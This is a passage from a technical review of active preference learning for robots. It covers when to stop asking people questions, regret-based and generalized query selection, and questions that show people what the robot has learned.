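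Bıyık and colleagues noted in 2020 that the rule doesn't carry over to volume removal, because the robot can ask the person to compare a clip with itself. If the robot measures volume as a share of its current belief, this question always removes 0.5, so with any fixed threshold below 0.5 the robot never stops. If it measures volume as a share of its starting belief, each such question removes half as much as the one before. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot would stop after four questions, having learned nothing.

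### What is a person's time worth in bits?

Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the cost could stand for the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot subtracts the cost from an information gain, so the designer has to express it in bits, and there is no obvious way to convert seconds into bits.

The minimum information a question must add to be worth asking strongly affects how many questions the robot asks. After many noisy answers, the width of the robot's belief shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers, just as the error of an average does. With $d$ unknown weights, the next question then adds about $0.72\,d/n$ bits. A robot learning four weights would stop after about 29 questions with a threshold of 0.1 bits, and after about 58 with a threshold of 0.05.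 Halving the threshold therefore doubles the length of the session, so a designer who can't say which threshold is right hasn't settled how many questions to ask.

One way to avoid needing an exchange rate between information and time is to divide one by the other instead of subtracting. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, choose questions by bits per second, using answer times they measured in a crowdsourced study. Their system learns to sort words into positive and negative. People took 4.4 seconds on average to label one word, about 6.5 to pick and label the most extreme of four, and about 17.3 to rank four. To reach 75% accuracy with simulated annotators, the system needed 1,310 labels, 468 selections or 191 rankings. Multiplying these by the answer times gives roughly 95, 51 and 55 minutes, so selection takes the least time even though ranking needs fewer answers.

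But a rate only ranks questions. One question always ranks first, however low its rate, so the robot still needs a separate rule for when to stop. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues end the session when the volume of the uncertainty region falls below a threshold, which the designer again has to choose.

### A cost for questions that are hard to interpret

For their main stopping test, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that favours pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in one feature, on the grounds that people may find such pairs easier to interpret. Writing $\psi_{i^*}$ for the largest feature difference, ignoring signs, the cost is

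$$c(Q) = \epsilon - |\psi_{i^*}| + \max_{j \neq i^*} |\psi_j|.$$

The cost is therefore a constant $\epsilon$ minus the gap between the largest difference and the second largest. The table applies this formula to three questions for the robot that is unsure whether a person is hurried or cautious and initially gives each a probability of 50%.

| Query | Information gain | Lead | Net value, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | Net value, $\epsilon = 5.1$ |
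|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast against roomy, $\psi = (3, -2)$ | 0.34 | 1 | 0.84 | −3.76 |
| Faster, same clearance, $\psi = (5, 0)$ | 0.26 | 5 | 4.76 | 0.16 |
| Faster and roomier, $\psi = (1, 2)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −4.10 |

At both values of $\epsilon$, the robot prefers the question about speed alone, even though it is less informative than the first.

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, all three costs are negative, so the robot gets a bonus for asking. Even the faster-and-roomier question, which reveals nothing about this person, has a positive net value. The robot would never stop asking, because the speed question would still have a net value of 4.5 after the robot had learned everything. The 2020 paper defines costs as positive, but the formula gives a negative cost whenever the lead exceeds $\epsilon$.

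The constant must therefore be at least as large as the biggest lead in the pool. But then the cost can override the information gain almost completely. A two-option question gains at most 1 bit, so the robot will never choose a question whose lead is more than 1 below the biggest. With $\epsilon = 5.1$, the robot will ask about speed until the gain from that question falls below 0.1 bits, and it will never ask the person to trade speed against clearance. A designer could reduce this effect by multiplying the lead by a small number before subtracting it.

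### What the stopping tests measured

Bıyık and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ so that the robot would stop when its learning levelled off, without trying to work out how much a question burdens a person. For each of 100 simulated users, they found the first question at which the last three alignment values lay within 0.02 of each other. They recorded the $\epsilon$ that would make the best net value zero at that point, then averaged $\epsilon$ over the 100 users.

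This procedure avoids the endless session. The recorded $\epsilon$ is the highest sum of information gain and lead in the pool. Information gain is never negative, so $\epsilon$ is at least as large as the biggest lead.

They then ran the robot with 100 new simulated users in each of the paper's four tasks. They kept a running total of information gain minus cost and compared it with the points at which the rule stopped the robot. In every task, the robot stopped with a total close to the best. The results were similar when every question had the same cost, $c(Q) = \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ tuned in the same way.

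These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. If every question has the same cost and the information gain falls steadily, the running total of gain minus cost must peak where the gain drops below the cost, which is where the rule stops. The tests do suggest that gains seldom recovered much after that point. However, they compared stopping only with asking more greedy questions, and a robot that planned ahead might have reached a higher total.

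The rule tries to maximise the running total, so a high total doesn't show that the robot had learned enough to behave well, or that a person would have wanted to stop then. All the users were simulated. The researchers tuned $\epsilon$ to the point where alignment levels off, so $\epsilon$ isn't an estimate of how much people value their time.

### Theorem 3 and its proof

*Asking Easy Questions* states in Theorem 3 that the robot should stop if and only if $r^*$ is negative. One direction holds because asking a question with a net value of zero or more and then stopping is at least as good as stopping now. So the rule never makes the robot ask too many questions, judged by its own model and the penalties it assigns to questions.

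The other direction is that when every single question has a negative net value, no longer series of questions can be worthwhile. For a list of $k+1$ questions, the proof has two steps:

$$I(q_0, \ldots, q_k; w) - \sum_{i=0}^{k} c(Q_i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{k} \big[ I(q_i; w) - c(Q_i) \big] \;\le\; (k+1)\, r^* \;<\; 0$$

The first step uses submodularity, which implies that the answers together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. The second step replaces every question in the list with the best single question, whose net value is $r^*$.

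The first step is sound for a list of comparisons written in advance. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that information gain is submodular under conditional-independence assumptions like the robot's.

The second step requires that the costs never fall. If the cost represents boredom with similar questions, it rises and the bound still holds. But if people answer faster with practice, later questions may have lower costs than $r^*$ allows for, and the proof no longer works.

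The more serious gap is that the proof covers only fixed lists of questions, while the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answers. The same gap invalidated Theorem 2. Bıyık and colleagues withdrew that earlier guarantee in a 2020 paper, but the same paper repeats Theorem 3 with essentially the same proof as before.

### A case where the rule stops too soon

Suppose the robot wants to learn two unknown bits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has three questions:

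- X reveals $a$.
- Y0 reveals $b$ if $a$ is 0, and otherwise returns a coin flip.
- Y1 reveals $b$ if $a$ is 1, and otherwise returns a coin flip.

The answer to Y0 is 50/50. It carries no noise half the time and is pure noise the other half, so the noise averages 0.5 bits and the information gain is 0.5 bits. The same is true of Y1.

| Question | Information gain | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
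| X | 1.0 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| Y0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| Y1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.40 |

Every net value is negative, so a robot following the rule stops at once. But a robot that asks X learns which of the other two questions will reveal $b$. If it then asks that question, it gains 2 bits in total at a cost of 1.95, for a net value of +0.05 whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

No fixed list of questions does as well. Asking X and Y0 gains 1.5 bits for 1.95, and asking all three questions gains 2 bits for 2.85. After X, Y0 gains either 1 bit or nothing, an average of 0.5 bits, as the first step of the proof requires. A robot that adapts can beat that average because it asks Y0 only when Y0 would gain 1 bit.

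This refutes Theorem 3 as a general claim about information gain, but it doesn't show that the rule fails in the robot tasks that Bıyık and colleagues tested, where people compare trajectories and answer according to a softmax.

The softmax doesn't rule out such failures, though, even when all questions cost the same. Suppose the robot that is 90% sure the person is hurried has only two questions, which pose the same fast-against-roomy trade-off in two scenes and cost 0.14 bits each. The first question would gain 0.12 bits, so the robot stops under the rule. But there is a 30% chance that the person would answer "slow", which would raise the value of the second question to 0.28 bits. If the robot asked the first question and continued only after "slow", it would gain 0.204 bits on average for an average cost of 0.181. By stopping, it gives up about 0.02 bits of net value, which is a small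 loss.

### When looking one question ahead is enough

The robot's rule is a one-step look-ahead rule, which compares stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. According to *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), such a rule is optimal if, once another step isn't worthwhile, no possible outcome of taking it would make a further step worthwhile. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) calls this condition the monotone case, following Chow, Robbins and Siegmund. Without it, taking a step with an expected loss can make sense because the outcome may make later steps worthwhile.

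*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) gives an example in which one-step look-ahead works. An experimenter estimates a single number from noisy measurements, and how much each measurement narrows the belief doesn't depend on the reading. The first measurement gains 2.20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second adds 0.34 and the third 0.20. If each measurement carries a penalty of 0.25 nats, the best plan is to stop after two, and if the penalty is 0.5 nats, after one. The one-step rule gives the same answers.

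A surprising answer about preferences can make the robot less certain and its next question more valuable. This is most likely to matter when the robot is confident but wrong, and a robot is also most likely to stop asking when it is confident. An adaptive submodular score, such as the one Golovin and colleagues proposed for noisy answers, would repair the proof, but a designer would have to express the burden of each question in that score's units instead of bits.

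The other remedy is to look further ahead. Cheng and Huan prove that, for a given way of choosing experiments, the best rule is to stop when stopping now is worth at least as much as the expected value of continuing, including the option to stop later. They train neural networks to estimate that value because computing it exactly is usually impractical. With less computation, a robot could check before stopping whether either answer to its best question would make a follow-up worth asking. For a two-option question, this takes only two more searches of the pool. The check would catch both of the failures above, though not every possible one.

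### Stopping when the robot knows enough to act

A designer can also specify how good the result has to be, without deciding how much a bit of information is worth. *APRICOT* (2024) describes a system that keeps a set of candidate preferences and makes the best plan it can for each. For each candidate, it then measures how much worse each plan would be than the best one available. When a plan's expected shortfall is below a threshold, the system stops asking and uses that plan.

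*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) adds a limit on the number of questions. Its recommended procedure allows a relative loss of 5% and stops when a bound based on that tolerance falls to 0.10, or when the number of additional comparisons reaches twice the number it started with.

These thresholds are easier to explain to a user than the number of bits a question must yield, but they don't solve the problem of looking only one question ahead. Krause and Guestrin show in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) that the value of information for a decision isn't submodular, because it may take several observations to justify changing an action. A robot that asks only when it expects the next answer alone to improve its plan enough to justify the question could therefore stop too soon, even if it chooses from a list of questions written in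 advance.

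## Is it enough to reduce uncertainty about the reward?

A robot that stops asking when it has a good enough plan uses the reward weights only to choose its behaviour. Yet volume removal and information gain both score a question by how its answer would change the belief over the weights, whether or not the change would affect what the robot does.

### Different weights, same behaviour

Suppose the robot that is unsure whether a person is hurried, with weights (0.8, 0.6), or cautious, with weights (0, 1), can choose among three trajectories:

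| Trajectory | Speed, clearance | Reward if hurried | Reward if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past the car ahead | 4, 1 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Hang back | 1, 3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Use the empty outside lane | 3, 4 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The fast-against-roomy question compares the first two trajectories and has an information gain of 0.34 bits. But the outside lane is best for both kinds of person, so the answer can't change what the robot should do. Even if the robot settled on the wrong candidate, with an alignment of only 0.6, it would still drive as the person wanted.

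In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) found the same pattern in the Driver task. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting trajectories clustered around a few values because many different weights produced nearly the same trajectory.

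### Asking about the costliest mistake

Wilde and colleagues choose questions by how much the robot would lose if it mistook one candidate for another. Let $\xi_a$ be the best trajectory under candidate $w_a$, and let $R_b$ be the reward under candidate $w_b$. If the robot acts on $w_a$ when the truth is $w_b$, its regret is

$$r(a, b) = 1 - \frac{R_b(\xi_a)}{R_b(\xi_b)}.$$

The robot adds the regret of the opposite mistake and multiplies the total by its belief in each candidate:

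$$P(w_a)\,P(w_b)\,\big[r(a,b) + r(b,a)\big].$$

It then finds the pair of candidates with the highest score and asks the person to compare their best trajectories.

When the outside lane is empty, the hurried and cautious candidates have the same best trajectory, so the score is zero and the robot has no reason to ask. If a lorry blocks that lane, the robot has to choose between squeezing past and hanging back. A cautious person would lose 67% of the available reward if the robot squeezed past, and a hurried person would lose 32% if it hung back. If the robot gives each candidate a 50% probability, the score is 0.25, and it asks the fast-against-roomy question.

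The ratio in the formula depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward wouldn't change anyone's preferences, but it would cut the 67% loss to 15%. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* restates the method using differences in reward, which avoids this problem.

Maximum regret also considers only two candidates at a time. If nearly all the other candidates predict the same answer, the robot may learn little from asking. Information gain takes the whole belief into account.

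The biggest practical obstacle is that the robot needs the best trajectory for every candidate. For the driving tasks, Wilde and colleagues computed one for each of 200 weight vectors, which gave 40,000 possible pairs. Their optimiser sometimes returned a poor trajectory, so they compared each result with a set of ready-made ones and kept whichever was better. Information gain can work with random trajectories, as long as the robot can compute their features.

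### Does maximum regret lead to better behaviour?

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain in three simulated tasks, using 200 runs of ten questions each. They measured path error, the proportion by which the learned trajectory falls short of the user's best one.

In Driver, information gain learned the weights more accurately than maximum regret, but the two methods did about equally well on path error. Maximum regret was ahead between the second and eighth questions, and information gain was slightly ahead in the last two.

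Maximum regret did better than information gain when there were more weights to learn. In a version of Driver with extra features, the average path error with maximum regret was close to zero by the eighth question. With information gain, the median error was still about 0.05 after ten questions, and a quarter of runs had much larger errors.

In the third task, a mobile robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that a user wanted it to seek out or avoid, and there were 19 weights to learn. The two methods learned the weights equally badly. But maximum regret found the right path in nearly every run after five questions, while information gain still had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight.

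Maximum regret also produced easier questions in the driving tasks. In Driver, simulated people had a 94% chance of picking the better option, compared with 84% under information gain. With the extra features, the figures were 96% and 92%. Under maximum regret, the robot shows two trajectories, each best for somebody and poor for somebody else, so the options tend to differ clearly in reward.

These results are more impressive because maximum regret used the less accurate answer model. Under that model, people choose correctly 85% of the time however close the options are, but the simulated people followed the softmax, which was the model used with information gain. But no real people took part, and the researchers judged both methods by how well the robot performed in the scene where it had asked its questions.

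That matters because a robot usually has to act in other scenes. If it learns only that the outside lane is best today, it will have no basis for choosing another when a lorry blocks that lane tomorrow. Learning the weights would let it choose a lane on both days, which is the main argument for keeping information gain.

Wilde and colleagues tested how well errors in one scene predict errors in another. In Driver, they moved the other car to create five new scenes. Path error in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new ones, compared with 0.28 for weight error. This favours judging a robot by its behaviour, at least when the new scenes resemble the old one. Very accurate weights, with an alignment of 0.98 or more, also gave no path error in the new scenes. In the building, neither measure predicted performance on a different route, because a robot learns little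 about areas that its first route doesn't involve.

A robot that learns the weights more accurately often behaves better too. *INQUIRE*, by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, used information gain about the weights to choose among comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and yes-or-no ratings. In simulation, the method had the best average results on both weight error and task reward. It was tested against DemPref and robots limited to one kind of feedback, so the results don't show how it would compare with maximum regret.

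### Choosing what counts as the same reward

Maximum regret suits a robot that needs one best trajectory. Other robots may need to rank many trajectories, or learn from questions in a simulator and then act in the real world. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* lets the designer specify which differences between rewards matter.

The designer supplies a function $f(w, w')$ that measures how alike two candidates are in the relevant respect. The robot then looks for a question after which two candidates drawn from its updated belief would be as alike as possible, on average:

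$$\sum_q \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q \mid w)\,P(q \mid w')\,f(w, w')\big]}{p_q}$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Answer $q$ multiplies the belief in each candidate $w$ by $P(q \mid w)/p_q$, so a pair of candidates has two such factors. Weighting by $p_q$, the probability of the answer, cancels one of the two denominators. The robot can therefore score every question with samples from its current belief, without drawing new ones for each possible answer. It must compare candidates in pairs, so 100 samples mean 10,000 combinations.

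In the driving example, let $f$ be 1 if two candidates have the same best trajectory and 0 otherwise. With the outside lane blocked, two candidates drawn from the starting belief agree 50% of the time. The fast-against-roomy question raises this to an average of 71%. With the lane open they always agree, so the question can't improve the score.

This choice of $f$ would again require a best trajectory for each candidate. The researchers tested three measures that don't:

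- **Log-likelihood** asks whether the choices that one reward favours are also probable under the other.
- **EPIC distance** compares reward functions while ignoring certain differences that can't affect the best policy.
- **$\rho$-projection** turns the rewards of a fixed set of trajectories into softmax probabilities and measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

The designer can compute these measures on trajectories from the place where the robot will work. If a feature matters to only a few of those trajectories, the robot asks fewer questions about it. Under information gain, uncertainty about that feature's weight counts in full, however few trajectories it affects.

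The researchers show that information gain is a special case of their formula, with $f$ equal to the logarithm of the updated belief in $w$. The connection is only formal, because this $f$ ignores $w'$ and so doesn't measure how alike two rewards are. They also give a guarantee for greedy choice, but it applies only when the objective is adaptive submodular, and they don't show that any of their three measures meets this condition.

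### Tests against information gain

All three experiments trained the robot in one setting and tested it in another. Simulated people gave the answers, which were consistent with their true rewards about 95% of the time.

The first experiment used artificial trajectories with 15 features, ten of which followed a different distribution in the new setting. Over 50 runs, log-likelihood and $\rho$-projection both beat information gain, and each did best on its own measure.

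In the second, a robot arm had to learn where a patient wanted a spoon. It asked its questions using one model of arm, and the researchers judged it on another. Over 100 runs, choosing questions by any of the three measures worked better than choosing them by information gain, whichever measure the researchers used to judge the result.

The third used comments from two Reddit forums, one for veterinary questions and one for philosophy. Each simulated person had random weights on features such as readability and sentiment. The new methods again beat information gain when the researchers applied the learned rewards to the philosophy forum. But log-likelihood eventually beat $\rho$-projection even on $\rho$-projection's own measure, so matching the score to the goal doesn't always give the best result. The researchers suggest greedy choice may be responsible.

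In each test, the new methods had examples from the setting where the robot would be judged, and information gain did not. Some of their advantage may come from this extra knowledge. Without a test in which the robot learns and acts in the same setting, it is hard to tell how much of it comes from ignoring irrelevant differences between rewards. The experiments also left out maximum regret.

Information gain is a reasonable default when a designer doesn't know where the robot will work and so can't choose representative trajectories for $f$. The designer can also change what the information is about. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* cites work by Lindner and colleagues that maximises information about the differences among plausibly optimal policies instead of about every weight. In the driving example, the fast-against-roomy question gives 0.34 bits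 about which trajectory is best when the lane is blocked, and none about which is best when it is open. The problem of irrelevant weights is therefore an objection to trying to learn every weight, and measuring what the robot learns in bits can still make sense.

### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People who answer a robot's questions also look to those questions for signs of its progress, and an informative question can mislead them. In the dish-stacking example from Habibian and colleagues, the robot knows it should stack the dishes and is unsure only about how high to carry them. But its most informative question might compare a low trajectory that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't.

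A question can also show the person what the robot is unsure about without giving the robot any useful information. Suppose both trajectories stack the dishes, but one starts low and ends high while the other does the reverse. The person can see that the robot is unsure only about height. But if the robot uses average height as its feature, $\psi$ is zero because the average is the same for both trajectories, and the answer provides no information.

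Habibian and colleagues balance the two aims by choosing the question with the highest value of

$$I(w; q) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*).$$

Here $z^*$ summarises what the robot has learned. It contains the average features of the best trajectories under the robot's belief and their standard deviations, which show where the robot is unsure. The second term, $b_H(z^*)$, is how strongly the person would believe this summary after seeing the question. In this model, people remember the last few questions and expect the options to resemble what the robot has learned, varying only where the robot is unsure.

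The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. As with the cost of a question, the designer has to decide how much information to give up for something that isn't naturally measured in bits. Even with $\lambda$ fixed, the balance shifts over a session. As the robot learns, there is less information left to gain, so the second term increasingly determines which question it asks.

In simulations of 100 people, questions chosen only to inform the robot gave the person no more information about its progress than random questions did. When questions were chosen only to reveal its progress, the robot learned about as slowly as it did from random ones. Questions chosen by the combined score did about as well as the better method on both measures. The simulated people interpreted questions exactly as the robot's model assumed, but an online survey gave the model some independent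 support. After watching three revealing questions at a time, the 50 participants could generally tell which preferences the robot was unsure about.

Ten people then trained a robot arm on three tasks, answering eight questions with each method. They rated the combined method's questions as easier, more revealing and better focused (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.233), but ten people are too few to show that both methods learned equally well. The tests also seem to have treated several ratings from each person as independent, which would make the significant results look stronger than they are.

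In a second study, ten new people could answer up to twelve questions and stop whenever they thought the robot was ready. In the dish-stacking task, the robot was typically ready after two to four. People who saw informative questions never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. With the combined method, people usually stopped after about six. A slightly less informative question can therefore save time if it helps the person see when the robot has learned enough.

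The robot could also keep asking the most informative question and report its progress separately, for example by describing in words what it is still unsure about or by playing its current best trajectory. Habibian and colleagues suggest combining several channels in future work. Their studies didn't compare the new questions with informative questions plus a progress report, so they don't show that the robot has to convey its progress through the questions themselves.

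### Why late questions look mediocre

People may also expect the options to get better as the robot learns. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that information gain works against this.

Their argument is geometric. Suppose the feature vectors of the available trajectories fill a ball of radius 1, and the reward is linear in those features. If north is the direction of the person's weights, the best trajectory is at the north pole, the worst is at the south pole, and every trajectory on the equatorial plane has a reward of zero.

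Late in learning, the robot's estimate is close to the true weights. The robot chooses two options with nearly equal estimated rewards to make the answer hard to predict, so they lie at about the same latitude. It also places them as far apart as possible to make the answer less noisy. The ball is widest at the equator, so the robot chooses two opposite points on the equator. Both options have a reward of about zero, halfway between the best and the worst, even though the robot may know very well what the best trajectory looks like.

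Better options have to be closer together. In a slice where the reward is a fraction $h$ of the maximum, two options can be at most $2\sqrt{1-h^2}$ apart. When the belief is narrow and equally uncertain in every sideways direction, information gain is roughly proportional to the square of this distance. Options with half the maximum reward would keep about 75% of the information, and options with 80% of it would keep about 36%. A designer could improve the options considerably without losing much information, but the robot learns nothing if both options are the best trajectory.

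This conclusion depends on which trajectories are available. Information gain depends only on $\psi$, the difference between the options, and not on how good they are. If the set included two good trajectories that differed as much as the mediocre pair, a question about either pair could have the same score.

### A slip in the information-gain formula

The main text of *Improving through Interaction* writes information gain as

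$$H(q \mid \hat{w}) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(q \mid w)],$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the single most probable set of weights. In mutual information, the first term uses the predicted answer averaged over the whole belief. The paper's appendix gives that version.

The difference can affect which question the robot asks. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the person is cautious. The fast-against-roomy question then has a true information gain of 0.14 bits. With the single best estimate in the first term, that question scores −0.03, while a question with identical options scores zero. The substituted formula would therefore rank a useless question above a useful one, which is the fault that information gain was meant to correct.

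The geometric argument still holds, because the two formulas agree for two-option questions where the options are tied under the best estimate, provided the belief is symmetric around that estimate. But if the experiments used the formula in the main text, their results may understate how well information gain performs.

### Searching for better options

Dennler and colleagues build on CMA-ES, a search method that draws candidates from a bell curve and has the person rank them. It then moves the curve towards the ones the person liked and stretches it in promising directions. The options improve over time, but many look alike, which makes them hard to rank.

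Their version, CMA-ES-IG, spreads the options out:

1. Draw a large number of points from the bell curve.
2. Sort the points into as many clusters as there will be options.
3. Show the person the trajectory at the centre of each cluster.
4. Use the ranking to move and reshape the bell curve, and update the belief over the weights.

The "IG" stands for information gain, but the algorithm never computes it, and it doesn't use the belief over the weights to choose the next question. Clustering partly substitutes for information gain by keeping the options distinct, much as medoid selection did for batches.

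The researchers first tested the method on a weight-estimation task adapted from Fitzgerald and colleagues, with 100 simulated people who each ranked four options 30 times. The table gives the average alignment over the session.

| Number of weights | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| 8 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.810 |
| 16 | 0.606 | 0.692 | 0.718 |
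| 32 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.517 |

Learning was significantly more accurate with information gain than with CMA-ES-IG when there were four or eight weights, and significantly less accurate when there were 16 or 32. With 32 weights, information gain took 6.3 seconds to choose a question, while CMA-ES-IG took about 5 milliseconds. The poor results with many weights may be due to the difficulty of searching for the best question and sampling from the belief in so many dimensions, rather than a weakness in the score. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

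The methods differed much more in the quality of the options they showed people. With four weights, the average reward of those options over the session was 0.82 for CMA-ES-IG, 0.74 for CMA-ES and 0.00 for information gain, as expected from the geometry.

Four more simulations, each with four features, covered a lunar lander, driving, the design of a robot's face, and the design of its voice. Information gain had the highest average alignment in all four. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG was no more than 0.03 worse, but their main table shows a gap of 0.05 for the voice task (0.801 against 0.852). The appendix lists different averages for that task, with a gap of 0.015.

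### What people preferred

Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach one robot to hand over objects and another to express emotions through gestures. They rated CMA-ES-IG as significantly more adaptive than information gain (5.18 versus 4.48 on a scale from 0 to 8). When they ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63.

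People did not find information gain significantly harder to use than CMA-ES-IG, which fits the earlier finding that information gain's questions are easy to answer. Its low ranking seems to reflect a lack of visible improvement. The interface had a button that played the robot's predicted best trajectory at any time, so making a preview available was not enough to prevent the low ranking. The researchers don't report how often people pressed the button, and information gain might have ranked higher if the robot had played the preview automatically after each answer.

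The study also didn't ask people to rate the behaviour that each method ended up learning. It shows that people preferred answering questions whose options improved over time, but not that they ended up with a better robot. The simulations suggest that information gain would give the more accurate result when there are only a few weights to learn, if people were willing to keep answering.
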